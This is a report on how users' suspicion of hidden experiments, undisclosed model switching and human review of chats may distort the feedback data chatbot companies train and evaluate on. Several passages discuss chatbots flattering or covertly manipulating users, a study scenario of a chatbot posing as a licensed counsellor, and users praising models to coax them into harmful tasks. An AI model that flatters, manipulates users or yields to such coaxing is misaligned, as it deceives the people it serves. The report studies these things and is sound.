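# How Users' Suspicion of Hidden Experiments Affects the Data AI Companies Learn From

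## What companies collect from users, and what users suspect

Companies that run AI chatbots, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), keep conversations, ratings and usage records, which together make up deployment data. They use some of it to train later models and some for evaluation, which means deciding whether a new version is better than the old one or estimating how often a model misbehaves. Both uses mostly rely on people writing to a chatbot because they want the answer, and rating the answer according to whether they liked it.

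Some users believe that the company is running a hidden experiment, meaning a test of a product or model on people who haven't been told about it, or that the model itself is probing or manipulating them. This report calls either belief suspicion, whether or not it is true. A suspicious user may test the system in return, invent an identity, rate answers differently or leave, and any of these changes the data the company collects. The size of the effect is hard to estimate because no published study appears to follow the whole sequence, from suspicion to behaviour to damaged training or evaluation data, in a product that people actually use. Researchers have measured some of these steps separately, but the connections between them are inferred.

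### From a chat to a model

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had in force in May 2025. It concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, and that some offered no way to opt out. Outsiders can't be certain, because the policies are their main evidence and can be scattered; OpenAI alone spread its rules over at least six documents. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reported that training by default was still the norm among major chatbots in September 2026.

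OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* states that data sharing is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro plans, and off by default for business and education customers. Google's equivalent setting is called Keep activity. While it is on, Google trains on chats and human reviewers read a subset of them, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. An earlier version of the setting was on by default for adults, according to a March 2025 statement from Google. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* presents training as something the user chooses to allow, whereas Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) describes the same policy as training by default unless the user opts out. All three companies exclude temporary or "incognito" chats from ordinary model training.

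Opting out of training has an exception for rated conversations. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out presses thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Google does much the same, and collects up to the last 24 hours of the user's chats along with the feedback. Anthropic stores a rated conversation for up to five years, and may use it to study user behaviour and train models. People who have opted out can therefore still appear in the training data, but only through conversations they chose to rate. This is a small case of selection bias, the error that arises when the people or moments recorded differ from those that are missing.

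Companies read approval and disapproval from several kinds of record:

- **Ratings.** The user presses a thumb or leaves an emoji on a single answer.
- **Side-by-side choices.** The user sees two answers to the same message and picks one. ChatGPT does this from time to time, and so does Google's AI Studio, where Google's *Feedback policies* gives it the name "preference voting".
- **Implicit feedback.** The company infers approval or disapproval from what the user writes or does next. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, count praise, rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake (with or without a correction) and asking for clarification. Carrying on with the chat, or coming back the next day, can also serve.

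In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns users to different versions of the product and compares the groups. Each user sees only one version and may not notice the test. Users often mistakenly call side-by-side choices A/B tests.

A company can use the same user ratings both to train a model and to evaluate it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains updates to ChatGPT. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For one update in April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This used the ratings for preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people marked as better. OpenAI also evaluates updates before release with a small A/B test, in which it looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and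 usage patterns.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of how Meta trained a chat model on users' reactions, in this case the heart emoji that people can leave on its chatbot's answers. Roughly one message in a thousand gets a heart. The team assembled a million examples, labelled 1 for a heart and 0 for none, and raised the share with hearts to 10%. They used these to train a reward model, which scores answers, to predict the chance of a heart. The chat model then wrote four candidate answers to each prompt and was trained towards the one that scored best, with separate reward models scoring helpfulness and safety. The team compared three versions in a live A/B test, with at least a million prompts for each. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. It also used the word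 "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, against 0.7%, apparently because people tend to leave hearts at the end of a friendly conversation.

In this design, silence counted as a 0, so suspicious users who stop leaving hearts remain in the dataset, and each further answer they receive is recorded as one they did not love. Hearts are also scarce, so a small number of insincere ones could have a large effect. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as "occasionally adversarial", and they left adversarial examples in the training data. They also used the reward model for evaluation. Across ten earlier versions of the chat model, the reward model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users, and the team recommend checking that score before a release. Distorted hearts would therefore affect both the training and the pre-release check.

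| Record | Preference training | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs and emoji reactions | Yes, at OpenAI and at Meta (Han and colleagues) | Yes, at both |
| Side-by-side choices | Standard material for reward models; ChatGPT's own on-screen wording points to some such use | Yes, in OpenAI's A/B tests |
| What the user writes next | In research, with mixed results (Liu and colleagues) | A candidate signal for Han and colleagues |
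| Whether the user carries on or returns | A candidate signal, though return visits are hard to model | Yes, in OpenAI's A/B tests |

Implicit feedback is common but hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues annotated conversations by hand and found implicit feedback in more than half of users' later messages. They also had a language model label messages as positive feedback, negative feedback or no feedback, and its labels matched the human ones only 55% of the time on fully annotated conversations.

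### How a choice becomes a score

Side-by-side choices are a form of preference data, and the usual way to turn them into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out as follows. Each answer has a score $r$, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

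Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's score rises further above B's. Inverting the formula gives the score gap that a given split of choices implies: $r_A - r_B = \ln\left(P/(1-P)\right)$. If 70% of people choose A, the gap is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. If 90% do, it is about 2.2.

A company usually has only one vote on each of many pairs of answers. It fits the reward model to all the votes at once, making the recorded choices as probable as possible under the model. Each choice adds a penalty of $-\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which is large when the model scores the rejected answer higher and shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's.

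The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' scores to predict which one a user will choose, so scores of 0.85 and 0 predict the same choices as scores of 10.85 and 10. In *Stupid Feature*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one ChatGPT user complained about having to choose between two answers that were both wrong. Under this model, that choice carries no information about how bad the two answers were as a pair.

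The formula treats a choice as a noisy reflection of how good each answer is, with no term for why the person made it. A choice of A counts the same whether the person preferred A, tapped it to get the box off the screen, or thought it was worse and wanted to mislead the company. Even sincere choices are hard to combine. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the output as a single score that depends on whom the company sampled and how, and notes that this can give people a reason to report strategically when preferences differ between groups. People can have this incentive even if they don't suspect the company of anything.

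The effect of bad choices on the score depends on whether they cancel out. A forum user, Young, reports in *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data* often skipping ChatGPT's side-by-side choices or picking at random, because the two panes are hard to read on a tablet. Random picks pull the split towards 50%, but A stays ahead, so with enough choices the answers still end up in the right order. Errors in one direction are worse, because if the people with an ulterior motive all favour the same answer, they can reverse the order. Collecting more data of the same kind then only makes the company more confident in a wrong score.

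Feedback from ordinary users already contains errors that lean in one direction. OpenAI found that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Han and colleagues found that people seldom react warmly to a refusal, so their reward model sometimes penalised correct refusals. Filtering out these cases helped only marginally, so they relied on a separate safety score instead. The error that suspicion adds probably also leans in one direction if suspicious users respond alike, and is random if they don't.

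### What users suspect

Someone may believe that *the company is varying the product on them*. This is often true, since A/B tests are routine, and OpenAI's head of ChatGPT acknowledged in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that the service can switch models from one message to the next. Some of the testing is in plain view. The user who wrote *Give users an option to opt out of response selection* quotes ChatGPT's on-screen notice, "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT", objects to unpaid testing, and deletes the chat whenever the notice appears. Strictly, a test that comes with a notice is not a hidden experiment, yet the user responds much as a suspicious person might. (The user also asked ChatGPT, whose reply agreed that this was A/B testing "disguised as a 'feature'". Given what OpenAI found about agreeable answers, that is weak confirmation.)

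A different belief users hold is that *the model is probing them to learn something*, for example by asking a question to find out whether they are lying or how they react under pressure. Users can hardly check this from inside a conversation, and a chatbot's questions can have more ordinary explanations. In the Meta experiment, the two versions trained towards hearts ended their answers with a question about half as often as the baseline did, so changing one training weight can change how inquisitive a chatbot seems.

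The third belief is that *the model is steering them*, which raises the question of what counts as manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find that definitions draw on some mix of four ingredients: an incentive to influence the person, intent, covertness and harm. Covertness is the main difference between manipulation and both persuasion, where people know that someone is trying to influence them and go along with it, and coercion, where they know but do not agree. In manipulation, the aim stays hidden from the person being influenced. Manipulation need not involve a false statement. Mentioning some real and recent crashes may be enough to keep a friend off a plane. It also does not require a plan by the company, because training a model to win approval can reward any behaviour that wins approval, including manipulation.

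This definition makes the belief hard to test. Checking a chatbot's facts will not settle whether it has a hidden aim. Asking users whether a system changed their behaviour is not much better, since the question itself can incline them to say yes, as Carroll and colleagues point out.

These beliefs all differ from the now mainstream knowledge that companies store chats and train on them. ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) reported this and passed on advice from Jennifer King, who led the study of privacy policies, to redact sensitive files, use temporary chats and opt out where possible. A person can follow this advice, and so give the company less data, without suspecting anything. In the records, that person may look the same as someone who left because they thought they were in an experiment. Counts of opt-outs or withheld details are therefore poor evidence about suspicion unless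 someone also asks people for their reasons.

### From suspicion to data

For suspicion to harm what a company learns, several things have to happen in order:

**belief → changed behaviour → changed data → changed model or measurement**

The behaviour in the middle can take several forms.

- *Test messages*: the user sends something to find out how the system behaves, without needing the answer.
- *Staged personas*: the user presents a false identity or situation. If the company takes it at face value, it learns about a person who does not exist.
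- *Disengagement*: the user skips ratings, withholds details, opts out of data use or leaves.
- *Changed ratings*: the user marks an answer down (or up) because of what they think is going on, and not because of the answer.
- *Strategic feedback*: the user chooses feedback to influence what the system learns. Machine-learning researchers study a broader version of this under the name "strategic manipulation", which, confusingly, refers to people gaming systems.

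Liu and colleagues found something close to strategic feedback in conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. Many of the messages that led up to praise came from users trying to talk a model into harmful tasks, and they praised the model to encourage it. These users wanted a better result in the same chat and were probably not thinking about future training. But a company that used their praise as implicit feedback would train its model to comply with harmful requests.

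The evidence is strongest on how users' reactions change the model. Han and colleagues measured how reactions change a reward model, how the reward model changes a chat model, and how real users then respond, though they studied ordinary users, not suspicious ones. For deployed chatbots, the evidence that users' beliefs change their behaviour is much weaker. It rests largely on self-reports, such as the forum posts above, and on experiments in other settings. How changed behaviour affects the data also depends on things outsiders rarely see, such as how many users respond in a given way and what the company filters out before training.

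## Cases of undisclosed changes and tests

Hidden experiments on internet users predate chatbots. In January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people for a week, showing some of them fewer cheerful posts and others fewer gloomy ones, to see whether their own posts would change. Their posts shifted slightly. People who saw fewer cheerful posts, for example, used about one fewer positive word per thousand words. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics published the result in 2014, and the anger that followed was mostly about consent, because Facebook had relied on its general data policy instead of asking users. The journal, *PNAS*, later attached an expression of concern to the paper.

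Over several months from late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some comments were written as if by invented people, including a trauma counsellor. For others, the researchers had a language model guess a poster's age, gender and politics from past posts in order to tailor the comment to them. The forum's moderators told members in April 2025, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers dropped their plans to publish. A member who suspected that a commenter was a bot and had profiled them could have been right.

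Most people learned of these experiments from an announcement, whereas chatbot users usually have to notice a change in the answers and guess its cause.

### ChatGPT's safety router

In late September 2025, ChatGPT subscribers began to complain that the service was overriding their choice of model. They would select GPT-4o, write something emotional, and get an answer from a different model. Many of them preferred GPT-4o, an older model, for its conversational style. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* quotes one subscriber who objected to "silent overrides, secret safety routers" and called the model menu "UI theater".

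According to The Decoder, some users who went looking for proof identified a model called gpt-5-chat-safety that was answering in place of the one they had picked. One user's technical review found that the switch often happened on harmless emotional or personal messages, and on questions about the model's persona or awareness. Another model, gpt-5-a-t-mini, seemed to take over when a request might be illegal.

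Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, soon acknowledged the model switching in the post quoted by Willison. It came from "a new safety routing system" that OpenAI had started testing, which could send messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a reasoning model or to GPT-5. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked, but users could not turn the router off.

So the users were right about the switching, but it is less clear whether it was secret. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) had announced on 2 September that some sensitive conversations would soon go to a reasoning model, whichever model the person had first selected. This gave readers of the company's blog a rough idea of what was coming. But the post's example was "acute distress", which is much narrower than the "sensitive and emotional topics" in Turley's statement, and the chat window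 gave no notice of a switch, so people who only used the product had no warning.

Whether the substitute was an inferior model is mostly a matter of taste. OpenAI said it made the switch because reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to trick, but such models could still be less pleasant to talk to. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published a month later, OpenAI reported that an update to the default model had cut undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%.

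A user who thinks that ChatGPT is assessing their state of mind is right in a narrow sense, because the router has to estimate from a message whether the writer is upset. OpenAI also describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of risk in a person's chats. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI's stated purpose is to protect people in a crisis, not to experiment on them.

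Many users then protested under the hashtag #keep4o, which predates the router. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o in August 2025 and brought it back after an outcry, and it retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, and treats the routing as one of several disputes that contributed to the movement. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the backlash and found that loss of choice and control was a recurring theme. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", one person wrote. Because that study is about the removal, it shows that people already resented losing the choice of model, but not how they reacted to the router.

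Neither study examines ChatGPT's internals, so the effect on OpenAI's data is guesswork. To find out what triggered the router, users had to send ChatGPT emotional messages and see which model answered. In a log, these tests could be hard to distinguish from real distress. OpenAI presumably knows which model wrote each answer, but it couldn't tell from a thumbs-down on a rerouted answer whether the user disliked the answer or the switch.

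### Claude Code's 40-line plans

In plan mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, writes a plan that the programmer can approve or change before it edits any files. On 13 March 2026, the developer ramoz (2026) complained in *Anthropic, Do Not A/B Test My Workflow* that these plans had shrunk from explanations with some context to terse bullet lists, and blamed a test that Anthropic was running on paying customers without telling them.

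Claude's output to the developer described instructions to cap plans at 40 lines, leave out any context section and "delete prose, not file paths". This is weak evidence on its own, because a chatbot can describe instructions it was never given. The developer also seems to have decompiled the program, converting it into more readable code, and found traces of the test there. Those details later disappeared from the post. Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, attributed this to Anthropic's terms of service, which they said forbid decompiling.

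The suspicion was correct, including the 40-line cap. The engineer who had run the test replied to ramoz in the Hacker News thread within hours. The instructions for plan mode had hardly changed since much older models that needed more direction, and the engineer hypothesized that with shorter plans, people would hit their usage limits less often and still get similar results. The test had several variants, and the developer and a few thousand others had received the most aggressive one, which had the cap. The engineer had ended the test because early results showed little effect on usage limits.

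By then the developer had apologised to a commenter who thought "silent experimentation on users" was an overblown way to describe an A/B test. After the engineer replied, the developer apologised again, this time "for the noise", and said a shorter plan would be fine if it better explained what was about to happen and why. This feedback is more useful than anything the engineer could have learned from a count of usage limits, and the developer gave it only after the engineer admitted to the test.

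Other people in the thread were less forgiving. One had spent around 400 hours building a system of rules to keep Claude's behaviour predictable, and found it "horrifying" that an employee could pick them at random for a test. Another pointed out that undisclosed tests stop customers from measuring how well Claude Code works for them, since a bad result might only mean that they were in the wrong group. A third replied that the answers vary from run to run anyway, so a competent study would already repeat each task many times. Repeating a task 15 times reduces the effect of random variation, but not the effect of a 40-line cap that applies to every run.

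Defenders of the test asked whether critics would prefer Anthropic to change the product for everyone at once without testing it. Some critics accepted testing but wanted Anthropic to give notice, offer an opt-out, or use volunteers. One commenter suggested that people who keep using the product stay on one model version and turn off automatic updates, which should reduce but not eliminate their exposure to tests.

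Suspicion could have distorted this experiment. The experiment measured how often people hit their usage limits, and questioning Claude about its instructions uses up some of the allowance. If a large share of the test group had done this, short plans would have appeared to save less usage than they did. One developer's questions would not noticeably change the result in a group of a few thousand people, but nobody has reported how many others looked into it.

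### Claude Code's decline in spring 2026

Broader complaints built up in March and April 2026 that Claude Code had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the reports to three changes and denied that the company ever degrades its models on purpose.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default "effort" (roughly, how long the model thinks before it acts) from high to medium, because long thinking could make the program look frozen. On 26 March it shipped a bug. The program was meant to discard Claude's old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, but it kept doing so at every turn, leaving Claude with less and less memory of why it had chosen its actions. On 16 April the company added an instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between actions and, for most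 tasks, 100 in a final answer. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with this instruction, but wider testing later showed a 3% drop on one test. By 20 April Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three.

None of these was an experiment, and Anthropic had announced the first in a dialog box inside the program. But users who miss an announcement can't tell a disclosed change from a hidden one. One commenter on Hacker News missed the announcement and learned of the new default only after the quality of the output "nosedived". The commenter lost about a day of work and now keeps the effort at maximum.

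Two unrelated experiments, an internal test of how the system queues messages and a change in how it displays Claude's thinking, made the memory bug hard for staff to reproduce. They took over a week to find and confirm the cause. User feedback was also hard to interpret. Each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and at first the company struggled to distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback.

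Anthropic credits users with breaking the deadlock, especially those who sent reports through the program's feedback command or posted specific examples that others could reproduce. In this case, distrustful users probably improved the company's data, but they did so through detailed reports, which contained much more information than a thumbs-down would have.

Detailed analysis can also go wrong. While medium effort was still the default, a user examined saved Claude Code transcripts and concluded that the depth of Claude's thinking had fallen by about 67% by late February. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the program had recently stopped showing the thinking, and that transcripts saved under the new setting did not contain it. An analysis of those transcripts, which Cherny assumed Claude had carried out, could therefore find no thinking even where Claude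 had done a lot. This made the 67% figure unreliable, but the user was right that something had changed. Cherny confirmed two real changes: a new mode in which the model decides how long to think, from 9 February, and the medium default. Only the first came early enough to explain a drop by late February.

### A month of identical questions

A more systematic way to catch a silent change is to ask a chatbot the same questions every day and look for a break in the answers. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, did this through consumer apps for 30 days from 13 September 2026. The five set-ups were Mistral's chatbot, Google's Gemini Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, the latter at two effort levels. Twice a day, in a new temporary chat, each scored 40 actions by US presidents and 15 hypothetical reforms,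 and gave a confidence level and a short comment for every score.

Vasilyev also asked the Claude models each day for their knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data end. Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026. On six days (18–21 and 23–24 September) it answered end of August 2026, and on one other day it gave both answers. Its judgments were different on those same six days:

| Sonnet 5's daily average | "August" days (6) | "January" days (23) | p |
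|---|---|---|---|
| Length of comments, in characters | 82.5 | 71.0 | < 0.0001 |
| Size of a reform's effect, from 1 to 5 | 3.41 | 3.67 | 0.0004 |
| How contested a reform is, from 1 to 5 | 3.49 | 3.78 | < 0.0001 |
| Presidential actions scored zero | 4.6% | 2.1% | 0.02 |

The last column comes from a permutation test. If the reported cutoff had nothing to do with the judgments, the six "August" days should look like any other six of the 29. There are

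$$\binom{29}{6} = 475{,}020$$

ways to choose six days from 29, and $p$ is the share of them that produce a gap at least as large as the real one. For comment length, that is fewer than one in 10,000.

The pattern within the period is stronger evidence than the averages. On 22 September, the one day in the middle when Sonnet 5 again reported a January cutoff, the length of its comments and its ratings of how contested the reforms were returned to normal, then departed from it again the next day. A slow drift, or a busy week of news picked up through web search, would be unlikely to stop for a single day. Vasilyev concludes that Anthropic was probably serving a different model or configuration under the same name. It wasn't the next version, Sonnet 5.5, at least not as Anthropic released it, because that version gave its cutoff as June 2026.

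This still falls short of proof, which only Anthropic's own records could provide. A model's statement about its own cutoff doesn't reliably identify it, and a change to the hidden instructions that the company places before each chat could alter both the stated date and the style of the comments without any change to the underlying model. The test also treats days as interchangeable, which is a doubtful assumption for six days within a single week. The data come from one person's use of the service, so they don't show whether other users saw the same thing. Even if Anthropic did switch models, the reason might have been a gradual rollout or a shortage of computing capacity rather than an experiment.

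In the study's other unusual episode, Opus 5 became markedly more neutral on five of the seven days from 15 to 21 September. It scored 8% of presidential actions as zero at one effort setting and 14% at the other, compared with at most 2.5% on other days, and its confidence fell by about half a point. Its comments were as long as usual and its stated cutoff never changed, so asking the model about itself would have missed the episode. The episode ended on 22 September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and Vasilyev doesn't know what caused it. Sonnet 5 briefly returned to normal the same day, which weakly suggests a common cause on Anthropic's side.

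Mistral is a useful comparison because its change had a documented cause. On 27 September the company moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its chatbot, in a migration described in its release notes. Comments on the presidential actions went from about 31 characters to 90, and the average confidence in those scores fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5. Comments were longer and confidence was lower on every day after the move than on any day before it. Sonnet's change was small by comparison, and someone using it for everyday questions would almost certainly not have noticed.

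### The people who read ChatGPT chats

Some users suspect that a person is watching, which can affect what they type in similar ways to suspecting an experiment. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (September 2026) reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and to rate and criticise the replies. Part of their job was to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. Someone who works with the material told Cox that users wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

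According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, the contractors don't see usernames but can see a summary of the chatbot's memories of the user, which sometimes shows past uses and roughly where the person lives. OpenAI says it filters out personal information first, but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. When asked where it tells users that humans may read their chats, the company did not answer at first, then pointed to a help page after the story came out. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review, for users who have turned on the relevant setting.

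That month two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports their allegation that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations are, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent. Cox's reporting and OpenAI's response support the claim that the review takes place, but a court would have to decide whether OpenAI misled anyone and whether users had legally consented.

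When contractors review conversations, their ratings don't depend on whether the user was angry or suspicious, which avoids some of the problems with thumbs and hearts. But they are still rating replies to whatever the user wrote. If a user invented a crisis to see what ChatGPT would do, a contractor may judge how well it comforted the user without knowing that the distress was invented.

### What public complaints leave out

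The people who complain are a small and unusual sample. A few thousand users had the 40-line cap on their plans, and a post by one of them can't show how many of the others noticed, minded or preferred it. Wu's collection includes only posts with the #keep4o hashtag, which people who were indifferent to GPT-4o or glad to see it go had little reason to use. Some complaints also arise by chance. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so if one in a million had a run of poor answers through bad luck and posted about it, there would be more than 900 posts describing a decline that hadn't happened.

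Bad luck of this kind is common, because chatbots give varying answers to identical questions. In Vasilyev's study, when Gemini scored the same 40 presidential actions twice in immediate succession, it switched its verdict between good and bad in almost 4% of cases, or one or two per pair of runs, with no change in the service. Reordering the items seems to have shifted every chatbot's scores further. A user who compares today's answer with last week's answer to a slightly different prompt can easily mistake this variation for a change in the service. Better checks first measure the ordinary variation by repeating a fixed prompt many times, but few people who post complaints appear to do this.

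The larger gap in the evidence is whether users' anger changed the data. In their accounts of these cases, OpenAI and Anthropic don't say whether users rated answers differently, opted out of training or left once they suspected a test. To find out, a company would have to compare its records from before and after a disclosure, ideally for both users who had heard about the test and similar users who had not. The closest evidence is Anthropic's admission that the early complaints about Claude Code were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. If that variation could obscure real faults in the product for weeks, it could probably also obscure a change in ratings caused only by suspicion, either because the change was small or because nobody was looking for it.

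## What users say in surveys and interviews

Researchers can use surveys and interviews to reach people who never complain in public and to ask them for their reasons. They do not appear to have published any study that asks chatbot users whether they think they are in a hidden experiment, or what they do if they suspect it. The closest studies cover hidden instructions, manipulation, flattery and privacy.

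### Whose interests people think a chatbot serves

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before every conversation, usually without showing it to the user. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) surveyed 109 people about these prompts in *Who Controls the Conversation?*. About 43% said they already knew that system prompts existed, 45% said they had suspected something similar, and 12% had no idea. People who have just learned of a mechanism may exaggerate how much they had suspected it. About 84% saw some risk in system prompts, and biased viewpoints worried them most. One participant thought that companies might "manipulate the AI" into giving answers that benefit them, and another mentioned a "hidden agenda". About 89% wanted at least some transparency, and more than half of those who said when they wanted it chose when the system is updated. Users of ChatGPT and Claude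 Code complained that they did not get this kind of notice.

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about manipulation. Each participant read 11 short scenarios with two possible chatbot replies, one neutral and one that used a tactic such as flattery, an unrequested product recommendation or a sudden personal question. The researchers didn't tell participants that one of the replies was manipulative. Thirty-one participants noticed the product recommendations, but only 17 noticed the flattery. The paper's totals are inconsistent. It reports recognition in 310 of 374 cases, or about nine scenarios per person, but also gives an average of about 7.5. The higher figure may include people who agreed only after the interviewer had explained the tactic.

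Whom participants blamed depended on what the chatbot did. When it posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 held the company responsible, 8 the model and 2 the user. When it produced references that looked invented, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Participants also disagreed about a chatbot that suddenly asked a personal question, the scenario closest to a suspicion of probing. One felt it was "snooping", while another thought a more personal chat could be fun.

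Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, used 73 keywords related to flattery to collect 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's r/ChatGPT from July to December 2025. Many users believed that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose, to keep people using it and attract subscribers. Others blamed training on human ratings, since raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update fits the ratings explanation better.

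The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* presents a similar theory about A/B tests. It argues that companies probably judge these tests mainly by whether users stay and how much they use the product, because these are easier to measure than whether a chatbot helped someone achieve a goal. OpenAI does look at usage patterns in its A/B tests, but it also looks at ratings and side-by-side choices.

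### Whether people object to experiments

Some of the anger about A/B tests may have little to do with AI. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a list of safety steps that prevent infections. Some participants read that the director printed the list on doctors' badges, and others read that the director put it on posters. A third group read that the director randomly assigned patients to one method or the other and compared the results. On average, people rated the experiment less appropriate than either policy on its own. The same pattern appeared in many other scenarios.

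Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn replied in *The minimum mean paradox* (2019) that averages can produce this result even if nobody minds experiments. Suppose half of the participants rate badges 5 out of 5 and posters 3, while the other half do the reverse. Each policy averages 4. If people judge an experiment by whichever policy in it they like less, everyone gives the experiment a 3. In general, for ratings $A$ and $B$,

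$$\mathbb{E}[\min(A,B)] \le \min(\mathbb{E}[A],\mathbb{E}[B])$$

so the average of people's lower ratings can't exceed the lower of the two average ratings, and is usually below it. The same three researchers had also studied corporate experiments, in *Critical Condition* (2020). When participants found all the policies in an experiment acceptable, they accepted the experiment too, even if it involved deception and no consent.

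Members of the original team responded in 2020 by asking the same people to rate both policies and the experiment comparing them. Some people still approved of both policies but objected to the experiment. Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis then published contrary results in 2023 in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*. The aversion seems to exist in some scenarios, but how large it is and how widely it applies are unsettled.

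A chatbot company can respond to the two objections differently. If users dislike one of the versions, as the developer who received the 40-line plans did, the company can drop it. But users who dislike the testing itself will be annoyed even if both versions are excellent. These vignette studies measured approval, though, and someone who disapproves of a test may still use the product the same way.

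In 2025, Tran, Lu and colleagues studied secrecy more directly in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. They showed 300 US ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which an organisation received a user's conversations. The scenarios varied randomly in who received the chats, why, and whether the user had been told. Participants rated how appropriate each one was from 0 to 100.

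The average rating was 37.6, so people mostly disapproved. Failing to tell the user lowered the rating by 4.15 points compared with asking for consent in advance. Telling the user without asking lowered it by only 0.37 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The purpose made no detectable difference either, and ratings were about the same for training future AI models, fighting terrorism and personalising adverts. People seem to mind secrecy, but 4 points is small when individual ratings have a standard deviation of 31. Most of the disapproval remained even when the organisation had asked first. The scenarios were about sharing chats, and none described a company secretly changing a chatbot's answers to see what the user would do.

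### What people say they do

The most detailed interviews about what users withhold are three years old. Zhang, Yao and colleagues interviewed 19 people in July and August 2023 for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024). Eighteen used ChatGPT and one used Bing Chat. Fifteen of the 19 took at least one step to keep personal information out of their chats. The table lists their answers alongside responses from other sources that would also change a company's data.

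| Response | How common | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out or falsifying personal details | 10 of 19 (Zhang and colleagues) | Privacy |
| Avoiding some tasks altogether | 5 of 19 (Zhang and colleagues) | Privacy |
| Asking only for general advice | 4 of 19 (Zhang and colleagues) | Privacy |
| Sending test messages | 4 of 19 (Zhang and colleagues); some Reddit users (Noshin and colleagues) | Trying out the chatbot; catching flattery |
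| Posing as someone else | Some Reddit users (Noshin and colleagues) | Catching flattery |
| Checking answers elsewhere | Some Reddit users (Noshin and colleagues); some interviewees would (Shi and colleagues) | Flattery or one-sided answers |
| Instructing the chatbot to be less flattering | About 8% of discussions (Noshin and colleagues) | Flattery |
| Switching chatbots or giving up some uses | Some Reddit users (Noshin and colleagues) | Flattery |
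| Skipping a side-by-side choice or picking at random | One forum user (Young) | Screen layout |

Suspicion of an experiment is not among the main reasons users gave. The closest concern in the 2023 interviews was about human reviewers, which three people raised. One of them never gave ChatGPT a phone number or address because she feared a reviewer could track her. People may respond to a suspected experiment in the same ways, but these studies can't show how often.

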